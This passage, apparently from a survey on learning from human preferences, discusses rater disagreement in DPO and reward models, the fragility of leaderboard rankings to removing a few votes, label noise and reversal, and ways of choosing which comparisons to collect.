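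Averaging Bradley–Terry reward differences also has a weakness, because each difference measures how reliably someone chooses, which may not be how much they care. Someone who always spots a spelling mistake could have a difference of +10 without caring much which answer they got. Likewise, the group at −10 may feel strongly about Y or may just find the choice easy.

Standard training gives reliable raters less weight than a simple average would. In *The Sign Estimator* (2025), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias show that, with linear rewards and normally distributed feature differences, training recovers a weighted average of raters' preferences, with larger weights for people whose answers vary more. Their formula implies a milder effect than their conclusion that training ignores the most confident raters. When a rater's preference is very strong, their weight falls only in inverse proportion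 to its strength, so their influence levels off.

### Two answers from the same rater

A small amount of information about raters already helps. Shirali and colleagues correct DPO using pairs of comparisons that the same person made, without needing to know anything else about that person. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict how likely one rater is to give a particular pair of answers to two comparisons.
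2. Apply it to the same comparison twice. The chance that a rater picks X both times, minus the square of the chance of picking X once, measures how much raters differ.
3. Convert this into V, the variance of raters' reward differences, and use it to adjust the share of votes that DPO predicts.

The adjusted prediction is

$$\sigma(h)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

where h is the difference in average reward that the language model implies, σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, and α sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has α = 0, and the theory suggests α = 1. No rater has to answer the same question twice, because the model in the first step learns from different questions. It does have to extrapolate to the repeated question, though.

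In the first population in the table, 51.7% of people would pick X twice, while the square of 58.7% is 34.5%. With α = 1, the h that fits the data is about −1.6, so the corrected method rightly favours Y. In the second population, the variance is zero and h stays at +0.35. But the correction is an approximation and can overshoot when differences are large. If the smaller group were at −3 instead of −10, the true average would be +0.33 in X's favour, but the same calculation would give about −1.8.

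Shirali and colleagues tested the correction on simulated raters of three equally common types, with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses. Ordinary DPO favoured responses that suited the middle type, although responses that suited the other two had the highest average reward. With α = 1, the corrected method favoured these higher-reward responses, and larger values of α strengthened the effect.

### One answer from every type of rater

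With an answer from each type of rater on every pair, the average can be learned exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater chooses X over Y are e raised to the power of that rater's reward difference, Δ. Multiplying the odds for all the types gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose X})}{P(\text{all choose Y})}=\exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

Unanimous answers therefore reveal the sum of the differences, and so their average. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a version of the DPO loss that leaves out every pair on which the types disagree.

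This wastes a lot of data. Suppose there are three equally common types of rater, two that prefer X by 2 and one that prefers Y by 10. All three agree only 1.4% of the time, and about 399 in 400 of those agreements favour Y. The method gets the right order, but it relies on cases where both raters who prefer X happened to choose Y. It therefore depends heavily on whether the Bradley–Terry model describes people's rare choices correctly.

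Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of Bradley–Terry rater, any loss that is certain to find the best model given enough data must discard every comparison on which raters disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and outputs only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give them. Developers who train directly on comparisons must therefore choose between using all their data and being sure of eventually finding the best model. They can do both by training a separate reward model for each rater type, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the dataset, but this requires training and storing several models.

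The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on an Anthropic dataset, replacing the human labels with those of three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They measured how often each trained model agreed with the average reward:

| Training | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, one random type per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous labels only | 93.9% | 71.7% |

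The 4.3-point gain does not account for the effort of collecting those labels. For each pair, the researchers drew new answers from the simulated types until all three agreed, so they never discarded a pair. Real raters would not keep answering until they agreed.

### Assumptions in place of identifiers

The impossibility theorem allows people's rewards to take any form. Developers can sometimes do better with anonymous data by assuming more about those rewards.

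Aouad and colleagues assume that disagreement is symmetric, so that for every person whose reward is above the average, someone else's is below it by the same amount. The output that wins more than half of the comparisons then also has the higher average reward. Their *sign estimator* replaces the usual loss with one that counts only whether the model ranks each pair as the rater did, ignoring the margin. The estimator would still choose X in the first population in the table, where disagreement is lopsided, and one cannot detect this from the comparisons of X and Y.

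To test the sign estimator, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini simulate 200 people using their answers to a long survey. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. The angle between the learned preferences and the true average fell from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly fell from about 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used identifiers to sort raters into two, three or five groups, so having identifiers does not guarantee a better result.

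Linear rewards help even without symmetry if the dataset includes pairs of outputs with nearly the same features, because each rater's rewards for the two outputs then differ only slightly. For small differences the logistic function is almost a straight line, so the vote share reflects the average difference. If the differences in the first population were a hundred times smaller, at +0.02 and −0.1, X's share would drop from 58.7% to 49.5%, which is correctly below half. But it would take almost 40,000 comparisons to tell 49.5% from an even split.

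Binary comparisons can't distinguish two equal groups with opposite preferences from a population with no preferences, since every pair splits 50–50 either way. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that having each person choose once among three outputs is enough to tell these cases apart, given linear rewards, sufficiently varied outputs and some further conditions. For example, if half the people score three outputs 3, 0 and −3 and the other half score them −3, 0 and 3, the middle output gets only 5% of the choices, compared with a third if nobody had a preference.

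Having raters choose among three phrases instead of two improved predictions modestly in an experiment with three simulated personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated rater made one choice, and the researchers trained one model per inferred group. For the two opposite types, the best models predicted 58% of preferences correctly with three phrases, compared with 52% and 55% with pairs. Models trained on the true types reached 76% and 77%.

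Developers can also infer groups from many comparisons per rater. Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls to simulate respondents from four countries, with 32 questions per respondent. After inferring the groups, they trained one model to limit the largest *regret* of any group, which is the reward the group loses compared with a model trained for it alone. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its regret, so this target avoids the objection to maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. The largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

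Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report a larger effect from 60 simulated raters and 971 comparisons. Using a separate reward model for each inferred group of raters raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. This is weak evidence because the standard model did worse than random guessing, and the raters differed mainly in the length and style they preferred.

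### The case for a majority target

A developer may want to target the majority preference rather than the average reward. Each person then counts once, no matter how reliably they choose. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat following the majority as a basic requirement for fine-tuning, and standard training does not meet it.

If the strength of a preference counts, raters can gain by exaggerating it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, with linear rewards, nobody has a reason to misreport when a separate vote is held on each choice the finished model will face. These votes record only which option each person prefers.

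The two targets can also disagree about compromise. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader:

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

DPO favours the medium summary, which wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but many people would call it a fair compromise, since two of the three rater types prefer medium to long and two prefer medium to short.

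Majority-based methods also do well when judged by average reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average each method achieves in the worst case. For Nash learning from human feedback, this ratio is about half of a number that measures how sharply raters distinguish between outputs, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio. For RLHF and DPO, the ratio is at least about twice as large, and it can grow without limit depending on how the developer samples the pairs.

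Anonymity is also a problem when the goal is to find what the majority prefers, because the output most people prefer can lose most comparisons. If X's reward is 0.5 higher than the alternative's for 60% of people and 10 lower for the other 40%, most people prefer X, but X wins only 37% of comparisons. Repeated answers from the same raters could reveal this, since those who prefer X would often contradict themselves.

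### Several reward models

A developer can train several reward models that reflect the range of opinion instead of choosing one target. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of reward models *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the models that prefer the first output equals the share of raters who prefer it. The developer can then show users several answers, let them pick a model, or draw a model at random for each request.

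The method needs no identifiers, and it doesn't try to recover the real groups, which can't be inferred from the vote shares. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, but a set whose average squared error is at most ε needs only on the order of 1/ε models, however many raters there are. In practice, the researchers train the first model on the vote shares, train each new model on the remaining errors, and then readjust the weights.

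They tested this on three datasets with several human votes per pair and one with scores from other models in place of votes. Sets of two to four models had lower calibration error than the best possible single model, which always picks the majority's choice. But that model is easy to beat because it in effect predicts a unanimous vote every time. Predicting an even split for every pair would also beat it whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it was in two of the human datasets (63% and 74%). The result is more impressive on the third, a set of Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which predicts a probability for each pair, would have been harder to beat.

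Halpern and colleagues themselves doubt that answers should always mirror the population. They suggest that a neutral answer may be safer on highly contested issues.

### Answers without a stable preference

All these methods assume that people have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers reflect no preference, or one that the rater made up on the spot. In two datasets of human ratings, they looked for people who had rated the same or similar items more than once. One person scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When people rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

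Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but this doesn't prove that the new verdicts are better. Consistent raters also tended to give higher harm scores, and someone who rates everything near 100 will look consistent, so the filter may partly select for strict raters. The researchers did not test whether filtering improves reward models. They also studied ratings, and they accept that comparing two outputs directly is sometimes easier.

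In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifty people chose between chatbot answers and then explained their choices, but in 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. In 91% of those cases they didn't report the swap, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, though it doesn't show that people would have chosen differently if asked again. Because the swap came after the choice, it wouldn't have changed the label recorded in ordinary data collection.

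Wu also trained reward models on human comparisons after reversing some labels at random. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected outputs halved once about 16% of labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%. A narrow gap between two scores can therefore come from careless answers as well as from mild preferences or a divided population.

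Asking the same rater again would expose many unstable answers, but not every misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, and a developer who sees only their choices could mistake a difference in how they interpret the instructions for a difference in values.

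## How few comparisons can change the result?

A careless answer does little harm if thousands of other answers agree with each other. It matters much more if the result depends on a handful of comparisons. A developer can test for this dependence without knowing which answers were careless.

*Worst-case dropping*, which checks whether removing a few recorded answers could change the winner, is easy to confuse with two other methods. Finding the possible winners shows whether answers that raters never gave could change the winner. The *bootstrap* estimates whether a fresh sample of raters would change it. It repeatedly draws the same number of raters at random from the original group, with repeats allowed, and finds the winner each time.

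The table applies all three to the running example. The last two rows rank outputs by their average Borda points from the raters who saw them.

| Question | Method | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Could the missing answers change the winner? | Possible winners | Yes, B wins in some completions |
| Could removing a few answers change it? | Worst-case dropping | Yes, B wins without rater 1 |
| Would new raters change it? | Bootstrap | Perhaps, since A wins 17 of the 27 equally likely draws and B wins ten |

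If every rater has ranked every output, no missing ranking can change the winner. But the winner may still have led by a single vote, in which case one rater changing their ranking could change the result.

### How worst-case dropping works

There are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from a set of 57,477, and checking each one would mean fitting all the scores again. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, avoid this search with an approximation. They studied public leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to votes, each of which compares two models' answers to one prompt. To test whether the top k models could change, their program works as follows:

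1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Take one model from the top k and one from outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate how much the removal of each vote would narrow the gap between the two. Votes that involve other models count too.
4. Remove the votes with the largest estimated effects, up to a chosen share of the data.
5. Fit the scores again. If the two models have changed places, the top k was fragile. If not, move on to the next pair.

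The estimate in step 3 is the vote's *influence*, a standard tool in statistics. Removing vote n changes the scores by approximately

$$-H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-p_n)$$

where x_n has a 1 for the first model in the vote, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, y_n is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p_n is the chance of winning that the fitted scores gave it. The matrix H measures how much information all the votes together provide about the scores. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of p_n(1 − p_n). This looks like a slip, because it would give surprising results very little influence.)

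Suppose X has beaten Y in 90 of 100 comparisons and no other outputs are involved. X's lead is log(90/10), or about 2.20. Removing one of X's ten losses raises the lead by about 0.11, while removing one of its 90 wins lowers it by about 0.01, so each loss has roughly nine times the influence of each win.

The whole check takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

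The table shows how many votes Huang and colleagues had to remove to change the top-ranked model on each leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
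| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Lower places on Chatbot Arena were just as fragile. Removing three votes changed the top five, and removing one vote was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty. The problem also occurs outside language models. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top-ranked NBA team.

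Both Chatbot Arena votes were upsets. According to the appendix that prints them, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to Vicuna-13b on a question about packaging Python code and to StripedHyena-Nous-7B on a request for C++ project ideas. Both winners were far down the leaderboard. Removing the two votes moves GPT-4-0125-preview from second place to first, above GPT-4-1106-preview. Other passages in the paper swap the names of these two GPT-4 models. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it favoured GPT-4's answer both times.

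That makes the votes unusual but not necessarily wrong, since a voter may have wanted a shorter answer. The fitted scores depend only on which models were compared and which one won, so any other vote with the same two models and the same result would have had the same effect.

### Close scores and expert raters

Upsets can change the leader only when the leader's margin is small. Huang and colleagues had to remove two votes from the full data to change the leader. After they took out every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 more. After they took out every vote involving the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63 more.

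MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model leaderboards. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its 80 carefully designed questions and its 58 human judges, mostly graduate students. The questions probably matter more than the judges, because MT-bench was also fairly robust when a language model did the judging. It also includes only six models, so first place has fewer close contenders.

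Dataset size also affects the comparison. In a single contest with n votes, chance typically moves the margin by about √n votes. A lead of 2√n is usually considered good evidence, yet removing that many of the winner's votes would erase it. That is 2% of the votes when n is 10,000 but only 0.2% when n is a million, so large datasets can look fragile in percentage terms even when the evidence is good. Dividing the number of removed votes by √n instead of n is fairer. By that measure, MT-bench with expert judges is still far more robust, at 1.6, compared with 0.16 for Vision Arena and 0.008 for Chatbot Arena.

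### Random samples and the worst case

Removing votes at random has much less effect. Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials on each dataset, removing a random 1% of the votes each time. The leader never changed except on Chatbot Arena with public votes, where it changed in 23 of the 100 trials.

This result also shows that the two GPT-4 previews were effectively tied. Removing 1% of the votes at random typically moves the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error. Since this changed the leader in 23 trials out of 100, the gap must have been less than a tenth of a standard error. A fresh sample of votes would have been about equally likely to put either model first. For Chatbot Arena, ordinary error bars therefore already show that the order of the top two means little.

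Some leaderboards use bootstrap intervals for this reason. They rank a model below another only if its interval lies entirely below the other's, so several models can share first place. Huang and colleagues could still change which models were in first place by removing 29 votes from Chatbot Arena, 25 from Search Arena, 125 from Vision Arena or 160 from Webdev Arena. But in the first three cases, the removal only added another model to first place, which is much less serious than a new leader.

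Worst-case dropping is most useful where the bootstrap's assumptions fail. The bootstrap treats the data as independent draws from the population the developer cares about. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data do not identify voters and that one person may have voted many times. Analysts must therefore resample votes instead of people, which makes the bootstrap intervals too narrow if each person's votes tend to agree.

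The prompts may not be a random sample. The abstract of a keynote on this work, ICML's *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, notes that researchers often generalize from such data anyway, assuming that small departures from random sampling have small effects. That assumption is unsafe if a very small share of the votes decides the result.

### Fragile results the method can miss

When the program finds that a result is fragile, the finding is reliable because step 5 refits the scores without the removed votes. In all nine of the researchers' datasets, the removals did change the leader. The reported numbers are upper limits, though, since removing a smaller set of votes might also have changed it.

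The result may still be fragile when the program finds nothing. The program estimates the influence of each vote with all the others in place and then adds the estimates, but removing several votes at once can have a larger effect than that sum. In the example with 90 wins and ten losses, each loss has an estimated influence of 0.1, so removing all ten is estimated to raise X's lead by 1. Removing them would actually leave X unbeaten, and its best-fitting lead would be infinite.

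Several similar votes may each look unimportant because the others would remain if one were removed. In larger datasets this effect, known as *masking*, can also lead the program to choose the wrong votes. Removing one vote at a time and recalculating after each removal would catch some of these cases. Huang and colleagues did not do this, because a few confirmed examples were enough to show that the leaderboards were fragile.

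### From leaderboards to reward models

All these votes come from past leaderboards, not from datasets used to train reward models. A leaderboard ranks a few dozen models, each with many votes, while a preference dataset may contain tens of thousands of prompts with one label for each pair of outputs. Removing that label removes all the direct evidence about the pair. But a reward model is also trained on similar outputs to other prompts, so losing one label may barely change its scores.

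Removing a whole source of outputs may change the result more than removing single comparisons. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports that removing one influential model from a leaderboard can reorder many of the others. A developer makes the same kind of change by deleting all of an outdated model's outputs from a preference dataset.

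Swapping the order of two nearly equal outputs usually matters little. If their scores differ by 0.01, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters prefer the better one 50.25% of the time, so almost nobody would notice which one the developer chose. The same is true of the two GPT-4 previews.

Fine-tuning can make small errors in the scores more harmful because it favors outputs with high scores. Under the penalized objective from the first section, an error of δ in one output's score multiplies that output's probability relative to any other by e^(δ/β) in the best language model. If β is 0.1, overrating an output by 0.2 makes it 7.4 times as likely as it should be relative to the others. This does no harm if the output is as good as those it displaces, but it can do a lot of harm if the reward model has overrated a whole class of bad answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from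 Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this problem, in which reward models memorize errors in the labels and optimization then amplifies them.

Wu tested a simpler kind of optimization, in which a language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and a reward model picked the best from a set of up to 64. Wu then scored the chosen answers with a second reward model, trained on the original labels. When half of the first model's training labels had been reversed at random, its choices were no better than answers picked at random. Its own scores for those choices still rose as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were steadily improving. The scores rose because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of four.

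Errors can also spread to later data. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated control tasks in which training alternates with new comparisons. A mistaken reward changes what the system does, and therefore which behaviours raters compare next. When some simulated raters consistently gave reversed answers, training collapsed if it weighted all raters equally. The paper's method learns a weight for each rater, which can be negative, so it can make use of reversed answers. It works only if each answer can be traced to its rater and most raters are reliable.

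### Removing training comparisons

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) ran the closest experiment to worst-case dropping for a reward model. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on roughly 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They then used 100 validation pairs to estimate how much each training comparison helped or harmed the model's predictions, removed some comparisons and retrained it.

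Removing the most helpful 30% of comparisons reduced accuracy to about 56%. Choosing the 30% with a cruder measure, based only on whether two comparisons push the model in similar directions, reduced it to chance. The more refined measure of influence was therefore worse at finding the comparisons that mattered most, so a developer who relied on it alone would have underestimated how fragile the model was.

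Removing the most harmful 10% raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error for a test with 1,000 pairs.

These removals are far larger than two votes in 57,477. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias measured the damage from removing a chosen share but did not look for the smallest set of comparisons that would change the model's behaviour. They also did not use the reward model to fine-tune a language model.

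Two other experiments did measure fine-tuned models, with opposite results. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that helpfulness scores fell with smaller shares of a dataset of about 27,000 comparisons. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports better results after fine-tuning with a reward model trained on a cleaner subset of a dataset than with one trained on all of it. The choice of which comparisons to remove can therefore matter more than the number removed.

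### Reversing training labels

Reward models tolerate many random mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when random labels replaced half of the originals, and to 53.2% when all the labels were random. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half of the labels at random reverses only about a quarter of them. The result is therefore consistent with *PaTaRM* (2025), where an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model fell to chance with 50% of labels reversed.

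It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons, choosing either the pairs with the clearest difference in score or the closest pairs. For the smaller of two reward models, reversing the clear pairs changed the preferred output in 23% of test pairs, while reversing the close ones changed it in 40%. Wu explains that the model learns mostly from close pairs. This seems incomplete, because a reversed label on a clear pair should change the model more. The result is worrying because raters probably make the most mistakes on close pairs.

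*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies DPO when labels are reversed according to features of the outputs, such as length, instead of at random. The table shows the results for a one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the trained model orders correctly. The win rate is how often another language model judged the trained model's answers better than those it gave before DPO, with ties counting as half.

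| Labels reversed | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH_Golden, which has about 42,500 comparisons, reversing one label in ten lowered accuracy by only five points but left the model worse than before DPO. The preferred and rejected answers in this dataset come from clearly different sources, and Xu and colleagues think this encourages overfitting. The effect was much milder on UltraFeedback, where the win rate did not fall steadily, so differences of several points may mean little. The first UltraFeedback row used all 61,100 comparisons, while the rest used a filtered set of 42,400, so it is not quite comparable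 with them.

Xu and colleagues' version of DPO estimates the chance that each label is reversed, and it kept the win rate on HH_Golden at 88.9% with 10% of labels reversed. But their simulated mistakes followed the kind of pattern the method is built to detect, and real mistakes may not.

Changing many labels can also help. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 20% to 25% of labels in two public datasets that a reward model disagreed with, and models trained on the changed data with DPO had higher win rates.

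A consistent bias can do noticeable damage with fewer reversals. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reversed 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons, just under a thousand, to favour the longer answer. The reward model's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 49.9% on test pairs where people had preferred a concise answer, and rose from 41.8% to 44.9% on pairs where they had preferred the longer one.

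The researchers then calculated which training labels most reduced accuracy on the concise pairs, and reversed them. Reversing 3.28% of the labels recovered about half of the loss, and reversing 9.84% raised accuracy to 64.1%, higher than with the original data. These results overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the same pairs to choose the labels and to measure the improvement. Accuracy on the pairs with longer preferred answers fell to 38.1%.

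The method found real mistakes as well as planted ones. In the original dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels chosen at random. They agreed with 38 of the most harmful labels and considered the other 15 ties, so automatically reversing all 100 would have introduced almost as many errors as it corrected.

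## How should comparisons be collected and turned into training labels?

Correcting labels after raters have finished takes more of their time, so developers would rather ask useful questions from the start. Which questions are useful depends on whether the developer wants to find the best output for one prompt, order every pair of outputs correctly, or build a dataset that improves a model.

### Questions that could change the winner

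In the running example, Lu and Boutilier's procedure for reducing maximum regret first asks rater 2 to compare A and B. One answer from rater 2 could cut B's possible lead over A by 2 points, which is more than an answer from either of the others could do:

- Rater 3 ranked B above A, and the gap is widest if C lies between them. If rater 3 prefers A to C, the most that B can gain drops from +2 to +1.
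- Rater 1 ranked A above B. Only D could widen A's lead by lying between them, and it takes two answers to put it there.

An answer can reveal many of a rater's preferences without helping to identify the winner. Lu and Boutilier also tried a strategy that always asks the question guaranteed to reveal the most pairwise preferences. On the sushi data, it did no better than random questions. On the Irish election data, it needed 31.82 comparisons per voter to identify the Borda winner with certainty, against 31.22 for random questions and 18.57 for the regret-guided procedure. The regret-guided procedure has a smaller advantage when each question asks for a voter's next favourite, since every answer then supplies several comparisons. On the sushi data, this version needed 3.40 answers per person, against 5.50 when the software picked voters at random.

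All these answers came from stored rankings, so they never contradicted each other. The procedure treats each answer as final, so one careless reply from a real rater could end the questioning with the wrong output chosen. It also collects little information about outputs that can no longer win, although a reward model has to learn how bad outputs differ from mediocre ones. It requires going back to the same people about a dozen times, which is easier with stored rankings than with contractors.

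### Random pairs

Software can draw random pairs before rating starts, so any number of raters can work at once. Random pairs also let the developer control the distribution of comparisons. Standard training ranks outputs by how often they beat the rivals that raters saw, so when raters' preferences differ, the method of choosing rivals can change the ranking. If every pair had some chance of selection, the developer can correct for this by recording each pair's selection probability and weighting each comparison by the inverse of that probability.

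The drawback is that many random comparisons teach the model little. For a reward that is linear in the outputs' features, the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the information in one comparison as

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

where p is the chance that raters prefer the first output and Δφ is the difference between the two outputs' features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 when 90% of people agree and 0.01 when 99% do. But a close contest isn't enough. Two near-copies of the same answer also split raters evenly, and they teach the model almost nothing because Δφ is close to zero.

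*Optimal design* methods choose a whole batch of comparisons to maximize the total information, usually measured by the logarithm of the determinant of the summed matrices. This spreads the comparisons over all the ways outputs differ. The calculation needs an estimate of p before anyone has answered, and according to the survey, researchers have not fully studied how well such estimates work for deep networks.

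Developers can choose raters as well as pairs. If rater j's score differences are β_j times the common ones, the information in that rater's answer to a close pair is about proportional to β_j², so a rater who is twice as consistent supplies about four times as much. Sending most of the questions to consistent raters is efficient if everyone shares the same preferences, but otherwise it gives those raters more say in the result.

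### Near-ties or clear gaps?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about near-ties. Their aim is to predict the preferred output correctly in every pair. For each pair, they keep a confidence interval for the difference in score. If the interval excludes zero, the preferred output is already clear, and more questions about that pair are wasted even if the interval is wide. Their simple rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

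$$D-|\hat{\Delta}|$$

where D is half the width of the interval and Δ̂ is the estimated difference.

They compare the new rule with an older method that always asks about the widest interval. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small score difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. The older method needs on the order of d/ε² questions, and the new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 questions against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, about half of those 200 questions go to the near-tied pair, and that number rises without limit as ε shrinks. For fine-tuning, getting such a pair right may not be worth the effort, because either output would do.

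*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite recommendation. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote answers, a set of small networks predicted each answer's score and how uncertain that score was, and a selection method picked two answers to label. A large language model then scored both answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness, and the one with the higher average became the preferred output. The researchers used the datasets to fine-tune a model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

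| How the method picks two answers | Mean gain on four tests after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest gap that the predictions allow | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large Qwen model over a small one, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

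With the two wide-gap methods, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 chosen at random. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full original dataset, and random selection also did well. Searching for the best answer was counterproductive because it usually meant comparing two strong answers, which gave the model little contrast to learn from.

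The last row suggests a limit to these results, because it gave the largest gain after DPO without any judgement of the answers. The tests therefore seem to reward general quality, on which a large model reliably beats a small one. Most raters would agree about pairs with such wide gaps, so a dataset of such pairs would contain little evidence about questions on which people disagree.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that favors pairs with wide gaps and found no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs. In its setup, the model writes new answers throughout training and an AI judge labels some of them. The active method chose the prompts with the least predictable answers, then the pairs with the widest gap in DPO's implicit score. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The active method's one clear benefit was stability.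 When the researchers trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless, with a safety model as judge, random selection lowered its average score on general tests by 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while the active method left the score almost unchanged.

The two studies' results probably differ because of the answers available to compare. Answers from thirty models of very different ability vary much more in quality than answers from a single model. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active method, on models with at most seven billion parameters.

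### Swiss tournaments

When there are many outputs, software can organize the comparisons like a chess tournament. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 outputs with hidden values that followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points. According to the paper, a lead of 100 points gives the better output a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives it about 90%. Equal outputs tie a third of the time. The researchers measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with the hidden values. Three of their eight methods matter most here:

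- *Bradley–Terry* fits scores to random pairs.
- *Borda–Copeland* compares all 4,950 pairs and counts wins. Repeating the process and adding up the wins gives a Borda count; it matches Copeland's rule only when each pair has a single label.
- *Swiss InfoGain* works in rounds. After a random first round, it favours pairs whose results are hardest to predict from the current ratings, which means those with the largest p(1 − p).

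In a fixed-budget test, Borda–Copeland reached a correlation of about 0.96 with 4,950 comparisons. Swiss InfoGain did better, reportedly with about 550. In a second test, the researchers varied the budget from 500 to 20,000 comparisons and averaged over 100 runs. Borda–Copeland needed more than 15,000 comparisons to clearly overtake Swiss InfoGain, and Bradley–Terry needed more than 17,500. From these figures, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos calculate that Swiss InfoGain uses 83% fewer comparisons than Borda–Copeland and 86% fewer than Bradley–Terry.

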